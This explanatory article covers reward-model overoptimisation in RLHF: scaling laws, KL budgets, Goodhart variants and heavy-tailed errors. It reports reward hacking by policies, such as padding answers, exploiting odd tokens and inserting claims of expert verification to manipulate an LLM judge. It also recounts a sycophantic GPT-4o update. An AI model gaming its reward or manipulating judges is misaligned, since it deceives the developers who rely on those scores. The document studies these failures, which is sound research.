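# Reward-model overoptimisation and unreliable judges of personalised responses

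## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to optimise it too far?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, an estimate of how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and other language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy. Mathematically, the policy is a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt.

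The reward model's score is an imperfect measure of what people want. Overoptimisation happens when training optimises for the score so strongly that the score keeps rising while the real quality of the responses levels off or falls.

### From comparisons to a score

No universally good reward function, or formula for scoring answers, exists for chatbots, so developers have to derive one from human judgements. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents this as the basis of the method. People can usually recognise a good answer, but collecting their ratings is slow and expensive. A run that draws 16 responses to each of 10,000 prompts needs 160,000 ratings, and fresh ones every time the policy changes. With a learned score, humans don't have to rate every response, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023)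 gives this as the reason for using one.

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early and much-copied version of the method. The researchers wanted a model that writes short summaries of Reddit posts. They showed paid labellers two summaries of the same post and asked which was better, and they released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons. To build the reward model, they took an ordinary language model, added an output layer that turns the network's internal state into a single number, and trained the whole network to predict the labellers' choices.

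The link between choices and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers response A to response B from the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 judgements in 100 should favour A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. For each judgement, developers penalise the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the labeller's choice. In the first example, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if the labeller picked B. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average penalty over the whole dataset.

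Only the difference between two scores affects the prediction. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as scores of 2 and 1, so a reward of 2 means nothing by itself. Stiennon and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged zero.

The formula also assumes that each response has one underlying quality, which every judgement reflects with some noise. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists several ways in which real preferences break this assumption: they drift over time, depend on framing, and have many dimensions, which the reward model reduces to one number. A reward model that pools everyone's comparisons also cannot distinguish indecision within each person from disagreement between people, which matters a good deal for personalisation. A predicted probability of 0.73 fits a population in which everyone wavers between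 A and B as well as one in which 73% firmly prefer A and 27% firmly prefer B.

An LLM judge also scores responses, but it isn't fitted to comparison data. It is a general-purpose large language model (LLM) that receives written instructions and one or more responses, then writes a rating or a verdict. A developer can change its criteria by editing the instructions, whereas changing a trained reward model's criteria, which are implicit in its comparison data, takes new data and new training. Trained reward models tend to do better on the benchmarks built for them, according to *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on the subject, but LLM judges are cheaper to set up and developers use them widely. An LLM judge's errors also have a different source. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a policy trained against an AI judge is optimised towards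 one model's approximation of human values, and that the reward signal carries over that model's biases.

### Two ways to optimise a score

The simpler way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy does not change. A larger n means a harder search for high scores, but the gains come early. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the selected response beats a single fresh one at most n/(n+1) of the time, as measured by the same reward model. This ceiling is already 94% at n = 16.

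Reinforcement learning changes the model. The policy writes a response and receives its score, and an algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more probable. This repeats many thousands of times. With nothing to hold it back, the process can carry the policy a long way from where it started, so the standard objective subtracts a penalty for distance:

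average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. Researchers estimate it by sampling responses from the trained policy and averaging the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under that policy and its probability under the starting model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and identical models are zero nats apart. A policy that kept only 37% of the starting model's output (by probability), with the relative probabilities of those responses unchanged, would be about one nat away.

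Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and to keep its output similar to the text the reward model was trained on, where some evidence supports the reward model's scores.

The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the original model. In theory, the best policy under this objective multiplies each response's original probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one, a formula Beirami and colleagues also give. With β = 1, a response that scores one point above another gains a factor of 2.7 in relative probability. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, so when the penalty is weak, a modest scoring error can make the policy overwhelmingly favour the wrong response.

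Best-of-n has no penalty term, but selection also shifts the distribution of responses that users see. The usual formula for the distance is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.91 nats for n = 1,000. The second figure is about as far as a policy would move by confining itself to one part in 370 of its original output. Because the distance grows with the logarithm of n, each further nat takes nearly three times as many samples. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, went up to n = 60,000, and that bought them only about 10 nats.

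Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two possible answers, each with probability one half. However large n gets, the model can never move further than log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is much more accurate for long free-form responses, because each wording is so improbable that the n samples hardly ever repeat.

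KL divergence, measured in nats, is a good way to compare how hard different runs of one method have optimised, but a poor way to compare different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n does, both as it improves and as it fails. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, and it can also change its behaviour a lot with only a small increase in KL if the change is well targeted.

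### Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimisation

The proxy reward is the score that the optimiser raises. The gold reward is the true quality that the proxy is supposed to track. In real training, the gold reward is hard to measure because doing so would take many careful human judgements at every stage.

Gao and colleagues got round this by using a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of the human, and many later experiments copy the method. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies. They could then optimise against a proxy and check the gold score whenever they liked. The drawback is that the "gold" score in such a study comes from another neural network, which may be easier to imitate than a person.

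Overoptimisation means optimising the proxy past the point where the gold reward stops rising or begins to fall. How soon that point comes depends partly on the size of the proxy and how much data it was trained on. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which began as the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation about British monetary policy and was later reworded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

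People often confuse overoptimisation with overfitting. A model that overfits has memorised its training examples, so it improves on those and gets worse on examples it has not seen, by the same measure. In overoptimisation, as Lambert explains, the policy really does get better at earning the proxy reward, but the proxy was never quite the right measure. A developer who runs the ordinary check for overfitting, scoring the policy's responses to held-out prompts with the same reward model, may therefore miss the problem because the score can rise there too. Overfitting can also contribute to overoptimisation, because the reward model can overfit its own comparison data and the policy can then exploit the resulting errors.

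Many of these failures come from reward hacking, in which the policy gains proxy reward by doing something that does not serve the goal. Lambert's examples are long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, and the repetition of rare word fragments that raise the score because of some quirk in the reward model's training. The terminology varies. Wang and colleagues list overoptimisation among the near-synonyms of reward hacking, but they also cite a stricter formal definition, under which hacking occurs only when optimising the proxy lowers the expected true reward. A policy that pads its answers while their quality stays level is reward hacking under the looser definition above, but not under the stricter one.

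In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it endorse almost anything a user told it. The company withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's account, which Lambert discusses in *Lecture 9*, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this signal outweighed the main rewards during reinforcement learning. Offline benchmarks had looked good, and users in trials had preferred the new version. Some expert testers reported that the model felt off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, to back up their reports. The proxy was built from real users' approval, so a reward can be unsafe to optimise even when it comes from the people the model serves.

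### Reward models for one person

Standard training merges everyone's comparisons into one dataset, so the resulting score reflects something like the majority's taste. A personalised reward model adds the user as an input. The ordinary model computes r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y, while the personalised one computes r(x, y, u), where u can be any information about the user, such as past choices or a written profile (notation from Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *When Personalization Meets Reality*).

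The most direct design trains a separate model on each user's comparisons, which works if each user supplies enough of them. Another design shares one model across all users and includes each user's profile, history or learned numerical representation in its input. A weighted mix uses the same fixed set of base rewards for everyone and fits only the weights for each user. Personal-LLM, one of the datasets that Dong and colleagues use, simulates new users in this way by blending eight existing reward models. In the newest designs, a generative judge writes criteria for each user before scoring. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives personas and scoring rubrics from a user's preferences and draws on similar users to fill the gaps, while *P-Check* (Seo and Lee, 2026) trains a generator that writes a checklist to guide the score.

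All of these designs are judged by how well their scores agree with the ratings of the people they are meant to represent. In a 2026 comparison, the correlation was only about 0.3. Interpreting figures like this requires two statistics.

Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings of the same items match, such as responses ranked by reward score and by human rating. It ranges from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no tendency to rise or fall together) to 1 (identical order). It depends only on the order of the items, not the size of the gaps between them, which suits reward models because their scores have no natural unit.

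Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, the researchers agreed with one another on 73% of summary pairs. If chance alone would give 50% agreement, that is a kappa of 0.46.

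## How much optimisation can a reward model take before true quality falls?

How much optimisation a reward model can take before true quality falls depends on its size, the number of comparisons it learned from and the method of optimisation. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty to change the strength of optimisation. They then asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse while the reward model still predicted improvement. Under the strongest optimisation, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

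One curve of this kind shows that a turning point exists, but dozens are needed to work out what shifts that point. Gao and colleagues could produce that many because their gold reward came from a model.

### Two formulas for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of their 100,000 labelled pairs for testing. The response with the higher gold score was always labelled as preferred, so the labels contained no noise. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, after the researchers left out two smaller ones that barely beat chance. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, once with best-of-n and once with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. They switched off the KL penalty for the main runs. They set the starting policy's average reward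 to zero and scaled the gold scores so that one unit is one standard deviation.

The gold reward typically rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. When the researchers plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves took a simple shape that two formulas fitted. The square root is a natural scale because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance for small changes, so moving a policy twice as far in the same direction roughly quadruples the divergence.

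Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

R is the gain in gold reward. The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. In both formulas, a larger a means faster gains, and a larger b means those gains erode sooner.

The curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/2b and its height is a²/4b. (a/2b is the distance at the peak, although a caption in the paper gives it as the maximum score.) The gain falls to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the peak distance and four times the peak KL. For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1) and its height is b times that distance. The gain falls to zero at 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the peak KL.

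Suppose a best-of-n curve has the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25. It peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 147 samples.

| Samples (n) | KL (nats) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

In this example, 16 samples already give 90% of the best possible gain. Past the peak, quality declines slowly because KL grows slowly with n, and losing the whole gain would take about 24 million samples. Using 1,000 samples instead of 147 would waste a lot of computing but lose very little quality.

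Nothing comparable slows reinforcement learning. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.24, also invented values, the gold reward peaks at 1.08 when the policy has moved 20 nats, falls to 0.84 by 60 nats and returns to zero at 148. A somewhat better proxy, with b = 0.20, would move the peak to 55 nats and raise it to 1.48. Cutting b by a sixth has such a large effect because b appears in an exponent.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the gold reward well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker because they chose it after seeing all the data, then checked that curves fitted to the early part of each run could predict the later part. The formula also cannot be right at the very start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. They kept it because the alternatives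 with a finite slope there either predicted the later part of the runs less well or needed an extra constant.

Both formulas describe averages over many prompts, and results on single prompts are much less regular. In one example from the study, a 12-million-parameter proxy chose among answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Its top choice from 10 samples was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Its top choice from 100 was a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. At 30,000 samples the proxy picked an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. A developer who stopped at the average peak would stop too late on some prompts and too early on others.

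### What moves the peak

Larger reward models can take more optimisation before true quality falls. As the proxies grew, *b* fell smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count. In reinforcement learning, *a* hardly changed with proxy size, so larger proxies helped almost entirely by making the decline later and gentler.

More data also helps, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A reward model that guesses has an average penalty of 0.693 on held-out pairs, and training on 2,000 comparisons lowered this only to 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.684 and did not improve the gold reward, whereas one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655 and substantially improved the gold reward after optimisation. Gao and colleagues were surprised that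 larger reward models did not pass the threshold with much less data, and they mention that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this, so the figure of 2,000 may be particular to their set-up.

Policy size had little effect on how much optimisation the reward model could take before true quality fell. The researchers optimised a 1.2-billion and a 6-billion-parameter policy against the same proxy. The larger policy gained less because it started from better responses, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The larger policy was apparently no better at exploiting the reward model's errors. This evidence comes from only two policy sizes, both small by present standards.

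*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* successfully repeats these experiments with openly available models. Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. For best-of-n, the decline was hard to see at the values of n that the researchers could feasibly test, so they added 25% label noise to the comparisons to make it visible. A developer with clean labels and a few hundred or a few thousand samples may therefore never reach the point where best-of-n does harm.

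Training methods that use no separate reward model can also overoptimise. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the policy directly so that the preferred response in each comparison gains probability relative to the rejected one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on the Reddit summarisation task, with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset. For all three methods, quality rose with KL and then fell. When the penalty was weak, most runs peaked after a quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse.

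The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the result does not favour the logarithmic form over the quadratic. Larger models were less prone to overoptimisation, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or none. The earlier finding was that policy size hardly matters. It probably matters here because a DPO policy is also its own reward model, since its probabilities imply a score for every response, so a larger policy means a larger reward model.

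### How the limit grows with the data

A developer who collects ten times as many comparisons should be able to optimise harder, but the 2022 formulas do not say by how much. In that study a and b varied with data size less cleanly than they did with model size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, offer an answer. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, they find that the largest achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

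√min(log M, K)

They derive this from a simplified model. Every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses suitable as answers. The starting policy chooses among the suitable responses without regard to reward. The developer sees the M comparisons and may then pick any new policy within K nats of the starting one. However the developer uses the data, the average gain cannot exceed

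σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof establishes two separate caps, one from the KL budget and one from the data, and the lower of the two applies.

The KL cap exists because very good responses are rare. On a bell curve, responses more than z standard deviations above the average make up a share of roughly exp(−z²/2). A policy that produces only those responses has to move about z²/2 nats from the original policy, so with K nats it can get no further than about √(2K) standard deviations above the average. This cap would hold even for a developer who knew the gold reward of every response. The formal proof replaces the rough share with an exact inequality from information theory, which limits the gain to at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. Choosing the t that minimises this bound gives σ√(2K).

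The data cap arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing a response outside the data gains nothing on average. All of the gain must come from responses in the data that suit the prompt, and there are about 2pM of these. The best of N draws from a bell curve is on average at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, so even a perfect ranking of every response in the dataset could gain no more than about √(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations on average. A real reward model ranks them imperfectly and will do worse.

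This cap rises very slowly with more data because it depends on a logarithm. In the most generous case, where p is 1, the cap is 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by 37%. To double the cap, a developer would have to raise the number of relevant responses to its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

A developer can also get close to the ceiling. Aouad and colleagues describe a procedure that compares every pair among about √(2M) responses and picks the top-ranked one that suits the prompt and fits the KL budget. For large budgets, its gain is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling, even when the labels are noisy.

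This suggests a KL budget of about log(pM). A smaller budget leaves gains unused, and a larger one adds risk without increasing the possible gain. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats, which in best-of-n sampling means ten times as many samples. But p is an idealised measure of how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others, and nobody can measure it from a real dataset. A developer can therefore use the rule to adjust a budget as data grows, but not to set the initial one. When all the comparisons come from one user, there are usually few of them, so the rule allows little optimisation.

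The bound limits how high the gold reward can peak, but it does not cause a decline. In this model, an ideal proxy would score each response at its expected gold reward given the data. Optimising such a proxy harder could never lower the average gold reward, which would level off. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured must occur because real reward models depart from that ideal.

### The 2026 test

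To check the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and had a 4-billion-parameter language model write 600 responses to each. They paired the responses to get 300 comparisons per prompt, 300,000 in total. They then trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on ten dataset sizes, from 600 comparisons to the full set.

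The researchers then used each proxy to select among 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They tested both best-of-n and reweighting the responses by the exponential of their proxy score, which imitates the theoretical result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest average gold reward achieved at any strength of optimisation, then fitted a straight line to these peaks against √log M. R² is the share of the variation among the ten peaks that the line accounts for.

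| Proxy size | Labels | R², best-of-n | R², reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | clean | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6B | noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7B | clean | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7B | noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4B | clean | 0.972 | 0.970 |

In the noisy condition, the researchers drew each label at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of them. The fits are a little worse there, below the 97% to 99% range in the paper's abstract, but the pattern still holds. The gold rewards did not follow a neat bell curve on the four prompts they inspected, so the formula also seems to work when its assumptions are not fully met.

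The experiment is strong evidence that returns to data are roughly logarithmic, but much weaker evidence that they follow the square root of the logarithm, as the theory predicts. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with clean labels and best-of-n, a line in M has an R² of 0.571 and a line in √M has 0.803, which rules out anything like steady growth. A line in log M has 0.990, against 0.992 for √log M. With noisy labels, log M fits that proxy slightly better than √log M does. With clean labels, √log M fits the two larger proxies better, by a statistically significant margin. The two functions have almost the same shape over this range of data, so they are hard to tell apart with ten points.

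The design also changes three things at once, so some of the improvement may come from more varied prompts or longer training rather than from the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest covers 1,000. They trained on 600 comparisons per update and went through the data once, so the reward model received one update on the smallest dataset and 500 on the largest. The 2022 study separated training length from the number of comparisons by repeating a small dataset, and found that extra training on old comparisons brought no improvement.

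### Trained policies and human judges

The 2026 test involved only selecting and reweighting responses that an unchanged model had already written. Training can lead a policy to produce responses that it would almost never have produced before. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters with a KL penalty, using the average of two larger reward models as the gold reward. After 600 training steps, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward, depending on the pairing of policy and proxy.

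The gold reward in these runs levelled off, ending at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. In one run it peaked at step 370 and stayed flat, while the share of the proxy gain not matched by gold reward rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, which the main runs in the 2022 study did not have. A developer training this way might never see quality fall, but the later rise in proxy reward would not mean that quality was improving.

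More data shrank the unmatched share here too. With best-of-64, the share averaged 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. The first fourfold increase in data cut the share by 17 percentage points and the second cut it by 8.

All of these experiments since 2022 have used a model in place of the human judge, so they leave out any gap between the labels people give and what they want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball.

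*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) provides the missing human evidence. It trained and tested a 7-billion-parameter model on crowdworkers' preferences, using PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, which fine-tunes the model on its own best-of-n responses. With each method, the share of responses that people preferred to a reference model's rose and later fell. The same pattern appeared when a varied pool of simulated annotators, whose labels included random errors, replaced the crowdworkers. With a single GPT-4 prompt as the annotator, the decline disappeared, and best-of-n with 1,024 samples scored well above PPO, although people had preferred PPO.

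The single GPT-4 annotator agreed with people more often than the noisy pool did, but it was much more consistent than people are. A single GPT-4 label differed from the majority of three others about 10% of the time, against 35% for the crowdworkers. *AlpacaFarm* attributes part of the decline in quality under human preferences to the crowdworkers' variability, which makes the reward model worse. Noise cannot be the only cause, because Gao and colleagues saw the decline with perfectly consistent labels. But a developer who uses one consistent AI judge to decide how far to optimise, and then trains on human preferences, is likely to go too far.

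## Why does a score that tracks quality stop tracking it under optimisation?

Most of the responses in a reward model's training data are ordinary. Optimisation favours the responses with the highest scores, which may be rare in that data or missing from it. A good overall match between score and quality is therefore weak evidence that the highest-scoring responses are good. Two reward models can agree equally well with people on typical responses, yet optimising against one can improve responses while optimising against the other makes them worse.

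### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says a Goodhart effect occurs when the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapses under optimisation. It distinguishes four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Its examples come from school tests, wind gauges and colonial administration, but the categories also apply to language models.

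Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise. Suppose a reward model's score equals the true quality of a response plus a random error. Out of 16 answers to a tax question, the one with the highest score is probably better than average, but its error is probably also positive, because positive errors raise scores. Its quality therefore tends to fall short of its score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric. It is also the mildest of the four, since in this simple model the highest-scoring answer still has the highest expected quality.

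Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches responses unlike those on which the proxy worked. Suppose the labellers compared answers of 50 to 300 words and usually preferred the more detailed one. The reward model may learn that more detail is always better, a rule that is too simple but fits well enough over the observed range, and give its top score to a 3,000-word answer that is too long to be useful. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this from a change of regime, in which the proxy is right about the observed region but a different relationship holds elsewhere. For example, a reward model that is accurate on ordinary prose might give arbitrary scores to strings of random word fragments. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate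 because the change can be sharp.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the optimiser changes something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model can learn to reward length, and a policy can then raise its score by padding. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term only for interventions that change the relationship between the score and quality, not for selection among existing cases. By that definition, reinforcement learning is more prone to causal Goodhart than best-of-n. The longest of 16 answers from an unchanged model probably does contain the most information, but a policy in training can learn to pad in ways it seldom did before.

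In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the metric to pursue its own goals. A policy trained against an LLM judge might learn to add a sentence claiming that experts have already verified the answer. Wang and colleagues class judge manipulation separately from surface tricks such as verbosity, because the policy is treating the judge as something to manipulate. In practice it is hard to tell a policy that models its judge from one that has happened to find phrases that score well. The category also overlaps with the other three Goodhart effects, since Manheim and Garrabrant describe adversaries as working through any of them. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial behaviour in their experiments because their models were too weak for it, and they warned that their scaling laws might not hold for models capable of it.

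These effects often occur together, and the taxonomy is not enough to estimate how much harm to expect from a particular reward model. Two worked examples show why a correlation is not enough either.

### The same correlation, with and without harm

Take a proxy that correlates with the gold reward at r, and suppose the two are jointly normal, with both scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each then follows a bell curve, and

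gold = r × proxy + √(1 − r²) × noise

where the noise is an independent draw from a standard bell curve. Choosing a response by its proxy reward does nothing to the noise, which still averages zero. The selected response's average gold reward is therefore r times its average proxy reward.

The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If the proxy and gold scores have a correlation of r = 0.3, best-of-16 gains an average of 1.77 standard deviations on the proxy and 0.53 on gold. About 29% of the selected responses would be below average on gold, compared with 50% if the developer picked at random. With a perfect proxy, picking the better of two samples would gain slightly more on gold, an average of 0.56.

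The average gold reward never falls, however large n becomes. It also never falls under the reweighting that imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the gain is r√(2·KL). Plotted against √KL, this gain is a straight line, without the downward bend that Gao and colleagues measured. Optimising against a weak proxy of this kind wastes a lot of computing but does no harm on average.

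Aouad and colleagues take their experiments as evidence that reward optimisation resembles choosing among independent draws from a bell curve using noisy feedback. But their formula predicts only how high the gold reward peaks, not what happens after the peak.

Now suppose that 1% of the policy's responses contain a flaw that the reward model mistakes for a strength, such as an invented citation. The flaw adds 4 to the proxy reward and subtracts 2 from the gold reward. Otherwise, both rewards follow the same bell curves as before, but with a correlation of 0.41. The flawed responses reduce the covariance from 0.41 to 0.33 and raise the product of the two standard deviations from 1 to 1.10, so the overall correlation is 0.33/1.10, or 0.30. A developer who looks only at the correlation cannot distinguish this proxy from the harmless one.

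Gains in the table are relative to the average response before selection, in standard deviations of the unflawed responses.

| Samples (n) | Gold gain, harmless proxy | Gold gain, harmful proxy | Proxy gain, harmful proxy | Selected responses with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 1.6 | 8% |
| 16 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 2.1 | 15% |
| 32 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 2.6 | 26% |
| 64 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 3.2 | 45% |
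| 256 | 0.85 | −1.35 | 4.5 | 89% |

At eight samples, the two proxies are almost equally useful. At 64, nearly half of all batches contain at least one flawed response, and the harmful proxy almost always scores it highest. The harmful proxy also looks better if judged by score alone, because its score has risen by 3.2 at that point, compared with only 2.3 for the harmless proxy.

The correlation is an average over all responses, and 99% of those are fine. Strong optimisation selects responses from the top tail of the score, where flawed ones dominate in this example. The example's numbers are invented, and whether a real reward model has such a flaw is an empirical question. A small validation study could easily miss the flaw, because a random sample of 100 responses has a 37% chance of containing no flawed ones.

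Rank correlation would be even more misleading. Spearman correlation ignores how far apart the scores are, so a few extreme errors barely affect it. It is about 0.29 for the harmless proxy and 0.36 for the harmful one, so a developer who relied on it would choose the harmful proxy.

The method of optimisation also matters. Best-of-n can make any kind of response at most n times as common, so with n = 8 a flaw in 1% of responses can appear in at most 8% of the selected ones. Reweighting by exp(reward/β) has no such fixed limit. With β = 1, the four extra points multiply the relative probability of a flawed response by 55. The flawed share rises from 1% to 36%, and the gold reward falls by 0.28, at a KL divergence of about 1.5 nats from the starting policy. Best-of-12 reaches about the same divergence but raises the gold reward by 0.39. A KL budget that is safe for one method can therefore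 be harmful for another, even with the same reward model and starting policy.

### Heavy-tailed errors

According to El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, whether over-optimising a proxy is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the proxy and the true goal. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimisation doesn't help the true goal, and strong when it harms that goal. They prove that long-tailed distributions of the gap favour Goodhart's law.

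Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) apply the idea to RLHF in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error, and ask whether a KL penalty can keep the error from dominating. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. A bell curve's tail shrinks much faster, so it is light-tailed.

Suppose the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, so that the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then occur in one response per billion. A policy that makes them occur 1% of the time, and otherwise changes nothing, raises its average score by about 15 with a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats from the original policy. Making scores above 100,000 occur once in 10,000 responses gives the same gain with about 0.002 nats. The further into the tail the policy goes, the less divergence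 it needs for the same gain, so even a severe KL penalty leaves room for an enormous proxy reward. With a bell curve, the same gain requires more divergence further into the tail, and making scores above 1,000 occur 1% of the time would take about 5,000 nats.

If the gold reward is light-tailed, it hardly changes in these policies because so few responses are different. "Catastrophic" therefore means that proxy reward rises hugely while quality stays about the same. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training with the usual KL penalty is more likely to let both reward and KL divergence grow, which may still improve quality. They think the catastrophic outcome is more likely when developers hold the KL divergence to a fixed target.

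If the error is light-tailed and independent of the gold reward, and the gold reward has no upper limit, they prove that quality rises without bound as the penalty weakens. The harmless proxy above meets these conditions. The harmful proxy is also light-tailed, since it mixes two bell curves, but its error is not independent of quality, because the flaw that inflates the score also makes the response worse. With light tails, best-of-n would eventually find flawed responses good enough in other respects to bring the gold reward back to its starting level, but this would take tens of millions of samples, more than any developer would use.

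Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues warn that natural ways of relaxing it fail. In their counterexample, gold reward follows a standard bell curve. The proxy equals gold reward except for responses within one standard deviation of average, where it adds an error with mean zero and standard deviation 2. The proxy is therefore unbiased at every level of quality, and it has light tails. Yet raising the cut-off for acceptable scores from 1 to 4 lowers the average gold reward of the accepted responses from 0.74 to 0.32. This happens because, among responses that score at least 4, mediocre ones with a large positive error outnumber truly excellent ones by more than 500 to 1.

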